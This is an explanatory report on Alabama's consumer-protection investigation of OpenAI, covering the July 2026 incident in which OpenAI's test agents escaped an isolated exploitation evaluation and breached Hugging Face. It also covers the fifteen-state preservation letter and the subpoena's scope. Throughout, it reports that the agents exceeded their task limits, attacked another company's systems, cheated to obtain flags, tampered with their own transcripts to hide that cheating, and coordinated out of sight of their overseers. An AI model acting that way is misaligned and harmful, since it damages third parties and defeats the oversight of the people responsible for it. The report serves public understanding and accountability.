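# Alabama's consumer-protection investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach

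## The July 2026 breach and Alabama's investigation

In July 2026, AI models being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, began investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (the Alabama Act), a consumer-protection law that bans deceptive and unconscionable business conduct. As of early December 2026, he had announced no lawsuit over the breach, and no court had decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

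Consumer-protection law fits the breach awkwardly because legislatures wrote such statutes with sellers and buyers in mind. The direct victim was a technology company, and the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. Much of the possible case therefore depends on which models took part, what protections OpenAI had switched off, and when it noticed that something was wrong.

### What OpenAI was testing

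KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes Hugging Face as an online platform for AI models and data sets. Developers publish their work there for others to download.

The OpenAI models in the July tests ran as agents, meaning they could use software tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and work through many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures skill at attacking software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome-type browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. In each task the agent is given a known flaw and must turn it into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a secret code,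 the "flag", from a place it has no permission to access. University researchers designed the test, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the co-authors. In the published results, the two best models solved 157 and 120 tasks, with a two-hour limit per task.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in an isolated test environment, on computers that by design had no direct connection to the internet and were separate from the company's other systems. It also turned off several of the safeguards used in its commercial products. The main ones are classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous hacking work and block it. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it wants to know the most a model can do so that it can design suitable protections before release. With the classifiers on, the test would partly measure the classifiers. Wang and colleagues had also disabled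 safeguards for their main experiments, under the developers' trusted-access programs, so OpenAI's choice was not unusual for this kind of work. But it left the isolation as the main protection against the agents reaching other people's computers.

The agents also lacked OpenAI's commercial system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, and its "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The need to measure capability seems a weaker reason for omitting these safeguards, because an instruction to leave other people's computers alone need not hide how well a model can attack its assigned target. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold under its production set-up. This is reassuring about OpenAI's products, and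 it roughly indicates how much protection the July test lacked.

### From escape to disclosure

OpenAI had paused its cybersecurity tests after earlier trouble with agents on the same systems, and it restarted them on 7 July. It launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. From 8 July, some of the agents got past the isolation and reached the public internet. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

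Accounts differ slightly on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the models were looking for the solutions to ExploitGym and inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' recorded reasoning, give more weight to another motive. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how this scorer worked, though OpenAI was not using one of that kind. On either account, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack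 Hugging Face, and their original instructions limited them to the one flaw in each task.

About 700 agents took part in the attack between 11 and 13 July. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service, and accessed some internal data. Hugging Face had locked them out by 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and reported more than 17,000 recorded events, but Hugging Face did not know whose model the agents ran on. It had also reported the breach to law enforcement.

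OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs, but did not yet connect it to Hugging Face's announcement. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up. OpenAI published its disclosure on 21 July.

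By OpenAI's own dates, the alert that led to the agents' discovery came eleven days after they first reached the internet and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. The delay is among the more awkward facts for OpenAI in an inquiry into how it supervises its tests.

### Two models and a changed description

The agents in the attack ran on two OpenAI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though the version in the tests ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. The other was an unreleased internal research model of comparable size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the internal model powered about 95 per cent of the attacking agents and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 per cent. OpenAI's technical report gives no percentages but also describes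 the internal model as the main driver. Still, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on one of Hugging Face's production servers, and others retrieved rows from protected datasets.

The percentages are based on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, all supplied by OpenAI. The three investigators took no payment from the company and spent six days on its premises. They think the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board in the main period. There was too much material to read by hand, so they sifted it largely with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under examination, and they warn that it made errors. They also cannot rule out that another model played a minor role. Still, mistakes of this size would be unlikely to reverse a split of 95 to 5.

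OpenAI changed its description of the internal model within a week. In its disclosure of 21 July, it called the model "an even more capable pre-release model", a phrase that reporters repeated the same day, as in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In its August report, it added that only a small number of its staff had used the model, for research.

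The difference could matter legally because a consumer statute governs trade and commerce. "Pre-release" suggests a product on its way to customers, which is closer to commerce than a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. Marshall's office was still using the earlier wording more than three weeks after the correction, when it demanded all materials on the "pre-release AI model". Those records might show which description is more accurate, but for now the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account. Research and products are also less separate than the correction may suggest. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model got deep into OpenAI's own systems, in an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that this model came from the same family as its next release, Astra, but says the two had different later training, which shapes much of a model's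 behaviour.

### The attorney general's office

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who represents the state in court and can enforce consumer-protection laws on the public's behalf even if no injured customer has sued. In the announcement of the OpenAI inquiry, Marshall argues that "states have to act to protect their consumers" while leaving room for innovation.

Katherine Robertson, Marshall's chief counsel, signed the subpoena for OpenAI's records on his behalf. She has held that post since March 2017, advising him on policy and acting as his liaison with the state legislature and Washington (Blevins, *Robertson's AG win gives both sides of the Iron Bowl something to cheer*, 2026). On 3 November 2026 Robertson, a Republican, won the election to succeed him, with 54.9 per cent of the vote in the unofficial count (Alabama Political Reporter, *2026 Alabama election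 results*, 2026). She takes office in January 2027, so she will probably decide whether to sue. A change of attorney general can quietly end an investigation. That looks less likely than usual here, though Robertson will be free to set her own priorities.

### Investigation, claim and finding

Marshall's first step was to join a 15-state letter demanding records from OpenAI. Knowles (2026), in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, reported it on 4 August, and Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) dates the letter to 3 August. Alabama then took further action on its own.

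| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 August | Fifteen Republican attorneys general, Marshall among them, write to OpenAI and demand that it keep its records and stop the tests involved |
| 20 August | Marshall's office signs and mails a subpoena under the Alabama Act |
| 24 August | Marshall announces the investigation and the subpoena |
| 14 September | OpenAI's deadline to respond, at 10 a.m. |

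The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is an investigative subpoena, an official order to hand over information before anyone has filed a lawsuit. The subpoena and its certificate of mailing are both dated 20 August. Novaknown dates the subpoena to 24 August, but that was the day of the announcement.

Alabama is still collecting facts and may close the investigation without accusing anyone. To bring a claim, the state would file a complaint in court setting out what it alleges OpenAI did, which provision that violated and what remedy it wants. OpenAI could contest every part of the complaint. A finding would come later, if a court decided, based on the evidence or the parties' admissions, that OpenAI broke the law. Many investigations end before that point, and companies often settle without admitting anything.

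States have both investigated and sued OpenAI. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports on an inquiry led by states including New York and Colorado. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. Florida will have to prove its claim, while Alabama has not made one over the breach.

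In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Office of the Alabama Attorney General presents the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" as settled, then treats whether OpenAI violated the Alabama Act and other consumer-protection laws as an open question. Alabama Daily News' *AG Steve Marshall subpoenas OpenAI in hack investigation* attributes the "complete lack" phrase to the subpoena, but it comes from the news release. In the subpoena, Marshall's lawyers define terms and demand records without accusing anyone of a violation. They direct it to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and do not name Altman, whose name is in the release's headline.

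## The fifteen attorneys general's demand to preserve records and stop the tests

Seventeen days before Alabama issued its subpoena, Marshall and fourteen other Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked the company to keep its records of the Hugging Face breach and to stop the kind of testing that had led to it. The letter could not compel OpenAI to do either, but the request about records had some legal weight because courts can penalise a company that loses evidence it had a duty to keep. The request to stop testing had much less, and OpenAI seems to have acted only partly in line with it.

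### The duty to keep evidence

A preservation demand is a letter telling a company to keep records that may matter in a later case. Anyone with a possible claim can send one without asking a court. The company does not have to hand anything over, and it faces no penalty merely for not replying. An investigative subpoena, by contrast, requires the recipient to produce records. The Alabama Attorney General's office opened its subpoena to OpenAI with the words "YOU ARE ORDERED" and cited its statutory power to investigate. A court order is stronger still, because a judge can hold a company that disobeys in contempt, which usually means fines until it complies.

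In the subpoena, Alabama also turned the earlier request to keep records into detailed instructions. OpenAI must not destroy or lose relevant documents, and must notify the attorney general's office immediately if it does. For any document that no longer exists, OpenAI must state who destroyed it, when, how and why.

In American courts, the duty to keep evidence generally arises once a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, whether or not it has received a letter asking it to preserve records. OpenAI could probably foresee one by 21 July. By then it knew that its agents had broken into another company's live systems, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI itself was calling the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". The letter of 3 August made it very hard to argue that a lawsuit was unforeseeable. It also showed which subjects the states cared about, some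 of which went well beyond the events of July. A company might not expect litigation over an employee's complaint about an earlier test, for example, but it could hardly discard that complaint after fifteen states had asked for it.

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. The judge first considers whether the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and whether they can be replaced from another source. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. Severe sanctions require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the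 party that lost them, or decide the case against that party. Alabama's state courts follow their own case law and take into account how important the evidence was and how much the party was to blame.

The attorneys general warned Altman that a failure to preserve records "could result in spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue". The warning is accurate, but the threat is limited. Sanctions would require a lawsuit, and under the federal rule OpenAI would be unlikely to lose the case over an honest mistake during a clean-up.

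### Why logs and model files are difficult

Cleaning up after a computer intrusion tends to destroy traces of it, so evidence could easily be lost by mistake. According to OpenAI's technical report, in the first hours of 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI also wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised, reinstalled their software, and began rebuilding the surrounding systems. These were sensible security measures. OpenAI reports that it preserved the files the agents had stored on an outside service before removing them from public view. It does not mention copying the compromised machines before wiping them, and a state's lawyers would probably want to know early on whether it did.

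Some records were at risk before the breach. Since May, agents had been leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, the service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test machines. OpenAI rebuilt that service on 5 and 6 July after an outage. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rebuild cleared the message board. But OpenAI kept the old system's storage, according to the technical report, so the messages may survive. The rebuild would be hard to call spoliation in any case, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI had little reason to expect a lawsuit over such an attack.

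The surviving logs are very large and partly false. Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credit in their investigation. They found that agents had tampered with their own transcripts to hide their cheating from the automated scorer they expected. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases the investigators found were small trials, but they could not rule out having missed more elaborate ones.

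OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, in which case the states would need both sets. Either way, to check what the agents did, investigators would need records that the agents could not alter, such as independent network logs, as well as the transcripts.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, and developers save many versions as training proceeds. OpenAI locked down the weights of the internal research model and related models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. Four days later it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. OpenAI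 therefore appears to have kept the most important model, although the late discovery suggests that finding every version was not easy.

Keeping the files may still not be enough. To learn whether the model would attack an outside company again, or whether a particular safeguard would have stopped it, an expert would have to run it with the original instructions, tools and surrounding software. OpenAI has since rebuilt or removed some of that software. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. This restriction has a good security reason, because anyone running the model would be restarting a system that had already broken out of one test environment. If the case reached court, the two sides would probably have to negotiate who could run the model and under what protections.

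### What the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the group, and the letter is on her office's letterhead (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Fourteen colleagues signed it with her. Six represent southern states (Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Alabama, Florida and South Carolina), four represent midwestern ones (Nebraska, Kansas, Missouri and Indiana), and the others represent Utah, Idaho, Montana and Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, lists Alaska instead of Arkansas. This looks like a mistake, since Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, signed the letter.

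In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bird argued that OpenAI had managed a security test badly, then played down the breach and been vague about it. The claim that OpenAI played it down is hard to reconcile with the company's own word, "unprecedented". The charge of vagueness is fairer, because OpenAI's posts up to that point had not given the dates on which its agents escaped or attacked, and it did not publish its full technical report until 26 August.

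The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They did not name any statute or identify any consumer whose data the agents had taken. They relied on press reports and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, and some of this information was incomplete. For example, they described a single agent trying to steal an answer key, whereas Wijk and colleagues later counted about 700 agents and gave more weight to another motive. The attorneys general were therefore right to write "may", but they also wrote of OpenAI's "misconduct" as if they had already established it.

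They asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant material and listed eleven categories:

1. the breach itself, including any other accounts or services that the agents used in it;
2. how OpenAI discovered or became aware of the breach;
3. the "pre-release model" that took part;
4. internal reviews and investigations of the breach, and public statements about it;
5. cases in which models used login details exposed on the internet to enter other services;
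6. past and present evaluations of advanced exploitation, including any use of ExploitGym;
7. earlier intrusions by any OpenAI model or agent into systems it had no permission to enter;
8. notes that agents left for "future versions" of themselves, and OpenAI's response to them;
9. policies, procedures and oversight meant to keep evaluations safe;
10. concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing;
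11. OpenAI personnel who were involved in any of these matters or knew about them.

The list has no start or end date. Read literally, the sixth category covers every exploitation test OpenAI has ever run on any model, and each test can produce a great many logs. The duty to preserve evidence is usually narrower, because courts expect only reasonable and proportionate steps. OpenAI could probably defend discarding routine data from an old, uneventful test. It would have much more trouble defending the loss of anything from July, or of an employee's warning.

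The notes in the eighth category attracted the most attention and gave The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* its headline. The attorneys general based their description on a Reuters report that the notes told agents how to free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. OpenAI later gave a more mundane account of how agents came to leave notes in general. An agent would write something into a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test the system, and others would find it and infer that they could communicate there. The notes could still be harmful, since agents went on to share methods of reaching the internet in the same way. OpenAI's account suggests that the relevant records are scattered through its infrastructure and may be hard to identify as notes.

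The attorneys general also cited "red flags" from before July, which bear mainly on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

The attorneys general used their firmest wording about employees. They "ask" OpenAI to preserve records and stop the tests, but they "demand" that nobody at the company suffer for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. The word "harmful" widens the protection, because whistleblower laws often cover only reports of suspected lawbreaking, and an employee might think a test reckless without thinking it illegal. The attorneys general cited no statute for this wider protection, so it depends on OpenAI agreeing to it. They had a practical reason to seek it, since much of what outsiders knew about OpenAI's testing came from unnamed people familiar with it. Alabama later sought the names of employees who had raised concerns.

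### The request to stop testing

In their letter, the attorneys general used the phrase "cease and desist," which means to stop an activity and not resume it. The phrase appears both in binding orders, which courts and some government agencies can issue, and in nonbinding letters.

The attorneys general took their description of the tests from OpenAI's 21 July disclosure, where OpenAI wrote that the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". They asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations of this kind immediately. The demand covers more than ExploitGym, since OpenAI has other tests of the same skill, but the company could continue most of its work, including training models, selling them and testing them for other dangers.

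It could also let outsiders carry out similar tests. OpenAI has separately disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations run by third parties, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. A halt to internal evaluations would not have stopped such tests. It also would not have prevented the earliest trouble with Artifactory, in May, when agents tried to get around their internet restrictions during ordinary training, in one case because a spreadsheet task depended on files they could not open. If the attorneys general wanted to keep agents from escaping, they targeted the activity that had caused the most harm so far, but agents had also got out during other activities.

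The announcements from Iowa and Alabama make the request explicitly conditional, calling on OpenAI to stop the tests "unless and until" it shows that it can run them in a controlled and responsible way. The letter is slightly less clear because it makes an immediate, unqualified request to stop, then gives the condition in the next sentence, which warns that the tests pose an imminent risk until OpenAI makes that showing. The natural reading is still that testing could resume afterwards. The attorneys general did not specify what evidence would satisfy them, who would judge it or how long that would take.

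The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) later described the halt as a demand and a key point of the letter. OpenAI was free to refuse unless a court ordered it to stop the tests. To get such an order, called an injunction, an attorney general would have to sue and persuade a judge. Before granting one early in a case, judges usually consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether serious harm is likely in the meantime. The attorneys general may have had this in mind when they warned of "imminent" and "irreparable" harm, since both terms are common in requests for injunctions.

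The letter could still matter without an injunction. A company that continues after a written warning will find it harder to claim later that it did not understand the risk. Publicly defying fifteen states would also hurt it politically, though this is difficult to measure.

### Whether a halt would improve safety

The main objection to stopping these tests is that OpenAI runs them to design suitable safeguards. If it stops measuring what its models can do, it may release one whose abilities it has underestimated.

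Events soon after the letter gave this objection some support. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal evaluations "over the past few days" had shown a large advance in the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. The company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever it ran as an agent. Without the tests, the company would have had less reason to take these precautions.

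OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Partly because of such results, OpenAI decided to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at launch.

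The company also used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to check whether its models would repeat the behaviour seen in July. It set up decoy targets in a simulated environment and watched whether models attacked them instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its commercial safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. A complete ban on exploitation tests would have prevented OpenAI from learning this.

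The attorneys general wanted the tests stopped until OpenAI showed that it could contain them, not banned permanently. They had reason not to rely on OpenAI's word. The company restarted its evaluations on 7 July after fixing the problems it knew about, and agents were on the public internet the next day. OpenAI has also accepted the principle of pausing to improve security. After the breach, it suspended some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until late August. The decoy test also suggests that OpenAI can learn a good deal about how a model behaves without giving it a way to reach anyone else's computers.

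A short halt would therefore probably have done little harm, and the breach justified one. The objection becomes stronger the longer a halt lasts, because the attorneys general did not ask OpenAI to stop developing or releasing models. If OpenAI had kept training Astra but stopped measuring its hacking ability, both the company and the public would have known less about a more dangerous system. The attorneys general could have made a better request by asking OpenAI not to release a model until the company had found a safe way to test it, and by defining what counts as safe.

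### What OpenAI had already stopped

OpenAI had shut down ExploitGym two weeks before the attorneys general wrote. OpenAI's timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* dates the first steps to stop active runs to 19 July. On 20 July, according to the technical report, the company began blocking the evaluation from running and removed it from its index of available tests. ExploitGym was still disabled on 23 July, and OpenAI was not automatically allowing even lower-risk cybersecurity tests to restart.

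The attorneys general may not have known about the shutdown, which OpenAI did not mention in its disclosure of 21 July or in the updates it added on 28 and 29 July. OpenAI did announce that it had deactivated the internal research model. The shutdown would have weakened any request for an emergency injunction at the time, because the test that led to the breach was no longer running.

OpenAI may not have done everything the states asked. The tests it described on 1 September included instructing models to develop exploits, which seems to fall squarely within the letter's wording. It ran at least some of these tests after 7 August, and so after receiving the letter. OpenAI would presumably answer that it met the condition by introducing more isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring that can interrupt risky activity. These are relevant improvements, and the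 attorneys general had not defined a standard that OpenAI failed to meet. But OpenAI seems to have decided for itself that the controls were good enough, and none of the fifteen has publicly agreed.

### Replies and further action

In a brief public response, an OpenAI spokesperson called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and said the company took the officials' questions seriously, The Next Web reported. OpenAI promised to give the officials its technical report and to publish its findings. It does not appear to have published a formal reply that accepts or rejects the individual requests. The technical report answers some of the states' questions, especially about how the breach unfolded and what OpenAI changed afterwards, but it is OpenAI's own account and cannot replace the underlying records.

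The Next Web described the letter as the standard first step before litigation. Preservation letters often precede lawsuits, but many lead to no further action. The fifteen attorneys general had not sued over the breach when Knowles reported on the letter on 4 August.

Only Alabama, of the fifteen, appears to have publicly taken further formal action over the breach. Other signatories may be investigating quietly, since states do not always announce their subpoenas. California, which did not sign the letter, later issued its own subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Alabama's subpoena reused several of the letter's categories of records almost word for word but did not instruct OpenAI to halt any evaluation.

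## What the subpoena orders OpenAI to produce

Alabama's subpoena contains sixteen requests. Seven concern the events of July 2026. The other nine have no time limit and cover the internal research model, staff complaints, other incidents and OpenAI's testing in general. Knowles reported in *Katherine Robertson* (2026) that OpenAI had not supplied everything the state wanted by mid-September. The most sensitive request is for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns.

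### How an investigative subpoena works

Marshall's authority to issue the subpoena comes from section 8-19-9 of the Alabama Act. The Code of Alabama's *Discovery of Information* (2026) lets the attorney general or a district attorney, before starting a lawsuit, order any person to produce relevant documents and physical evidence. The order must aid an investigation into possible violations of the act. No judge has to approve it first, but if the recipient refuses without a lawful excuse, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it.

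Under the subpoena, OpenAI searches its own files and decides, at least at first, which of them match the requests. Alabama's lawyers cannot enter its offices. Police with a search warrant can enter the premises and take what the warrant describes, but they normally have to persuade a judge first that they have good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The subpoena is less intrusive, but the state has to rely on the company it is investigating to search thoroughly and honestly.

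The subpoena also differs from discovery, the exchange of evidence after someone has sued. In discovery, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses, and the accusations in the complaint limit what is relevant. Alabama has not filed a complaint, so OpenAI cannot demand anything in return, and the state's demands need only be relevant to a possible violation, which is a much looser standard.

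Section 8-19-9 mentions documents, physical evidence and oaths, but not written answers to questions. Marshall's office nevertheless wants OpenAI to describe its safety measures and list the people involved. OpenAI might object that the state can demand existing records but cannot make the company write new ones.

### What the definitions cover

Much of the subpoena's breadth comes from its definitions. Marshall's office addressed Subpoena No. 26-0007, the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026), to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, but the subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include six entities: OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Global, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI, LP.

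The list of companies includes OpenAI, Inc., which is the former name of OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the group, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in that state's ChatGPT lawsuit. The list also omits OpenAI Group PBC, the main for-profit company. These problems probably matter little, because Alabama added all parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates, as well as officers and board members. OpenAI therefore cannot limit its search to OpCo, which runs ChatGPT. It would also have to search, for example, the records of the Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw OpenAI's review of the breach.

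Marshall's lawyers define the "July 2026 Intrusion" mainly by reference to two web pages: OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July as it stood on 6 August, and Hugging Face's technical timeline as it stood on 19 August. Fixing the dates prevents later edits from changing what the requests mean, and OpenAI had already updated its post on 28 and 29 July. This is a simpler explanation for the dates than the one in The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, which treats them as a sign of how the lawyers view OpenAI.

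The 6 August version already includes OpenAI's correction about the internal research model. Marshall's lawyers may have kept the phrase "pre-release AI model" only to identify that model, since the correction uses almost the same phrase.

The definition covers more than the attack on Hugging Face. It includes every event in OpenAI's post, in which OpenAI also disclosed that its models had entered "a few accounts" on outside services during other evaluations. OpenAI gave no dates for those entries, so the "July 2026 Intrusion" may include events before July. The definition also covers any other July incident in which an OpenAI model entered a computer, network or account without permission. That would probably include the separate incident of 19 July, when agents got deep into OpenAI's own systems.

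### What the requests could prove

| Subject | Requests | What the records could show | Reach beyond July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach and its discovery | 1–4 | Who was involved, which systems the agents used and when OpenAI knew | Only through the broad definition |
| Safeguards | 5–6 | How OpenAI protected the July tests | Preparations for those tests |
| Internal research model | 7 | Its purpose, its training and any plans to sell it | Yes, its whole history |
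| Staff concerns | 8–9 | Whether employees had warned OpenAI | Yes, without limit |
| Harm | 10 | What anyone lost because of the breach | Only through the broad definition |
| Other incidents | 11–13, 15 | Whether OpenAI had reason to expect an escape | Yes, without limit |
| Evaluation policy | 14, 16 | OpenAI's rules for testing and how it ran exploitation tests | Yes, without limit |

The records of how OpenAI discovered the breach may be especially revealing, because internal messages would show whether staff had missed or ignored earlier warnings. OpenAI wrote in its July post that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but its monitoring tool raised the alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

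The records on safeguards could help either side. OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the protections on its commercial products would have identified the incident as unsafe. OpenAI can use this to reassure customers, while Alabama can argue that the company had working protections and left them off. Request 5 covers only the measures OpenAI "implemented", so the state would have to look in the general records of the tests for the decision to omit others.

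Alabama demands "all materials" on the internal research model, with no exception for the model itself. The subpoena defines a document partly by Rule 1001 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which a "writing" can consist of numbers in any form. A model's weights are numbers, so on a literal reading OpenAI would have to copy them onto a hard drive and send them to Montgomery. The lawyers probably did not intend this, since their technical instructions are mostly about emails, spreadsheets and page images. Alabama should still have expressly excluded the weights, because a state law office would be a poor place to keep a model that had broken into another company's servers.

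The request about harm is narrower than most of the others because OpenAI need only produce enough documents to establish the losses, not every document on the subject. "Person" includes companies, so Hugging Face's clean-up costs would count. But OpenAI may not know those costs, and Alabama might get better evidence from Hugging Face.

Alabama wants records of every unauthorised intrusion by any OpenAI model, and of models finding login details on public services, even if the models never used them. These requests about other incidents matter because outsiders have examined the earlier events less closely. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse only 7 to 13 July.

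In its request about agents' notes, Alabama reused the letter's phrase "apparently for future versions of itself", which comes from Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Reuters could not establish a link between the notes and the breach. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

Two weeks before the subpoena, OpenAI described such notes as messages between agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The company could argue that a note to other agents is not a note to a future version of the same agent. Many of the notes would still fall under the broader requests about the breach, but Alabama could have avoided the argument by asking for all messages between agents.

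One of Reuters' sources also mentioned earlier tests in which monitoring systems had become disconnected. This may be the more serious allegation, but none of Alabama's requests is specifically about it. The closest is request 14, which covers OpenAI's policies and oversight for any evaluation, including "concerns about the lack of" them. An email complaining that nobody was watching a test at weekends would fall under this request. The Next Web observes that it is harder to produce evidence that something was missing than to produce an existing policy.

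Although Alabama is investigating under a deceptive-practices law, it does not specifically ask for OpenAI's advertising, its safety promises to customers or the number of people in Alabama who use its products. Florida's lawyers, by contrast, quote ChatGPT's marketing at length in their complaint. Alabama can collect OpenAI's public statements itself, and the company's internal records would help show whether those statements were true. But the requests seem better suited to proving that OpenAI was careless than to proving that it misled anyone.

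### Checks on OpenAI's answers

OpenAI may withhold privileged documents, which are mainly confidential legal advice and material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. It must list each one in a privilege log with its date, author, recipients, a short description and the reason for withholding it. The state can then challenge doubtful claims without first seeing the contents. If OpenAI's lawyers had discussed weaknesses in the isolated test environment before the agents escaped, the state might also learn that from the dates and descriptions in the log.

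Disputes over privilege are most likely to concern the investigation after the breach. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Sending a technical report to a lawyer does not by itself make it privileged, and courts have sometimes ordered companies to disclose such reports when the companies would have needed the same work for ordinary business reasons.

The subpoena also includes a continuing duty to produce, under which OpenAI "should supplement" its answer if it obtains more relevant material after replying. "Should" is weaker than the "must" and "shall" in other instructions, although the heading calls this an obligation. The duty matters because OpenAI was still investigating when it received the subpoena. It also has no end date, so Alabama could argue that OpenAI has to keep sending records of new exploitation tests for as long as its investigation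 of the company lasts.

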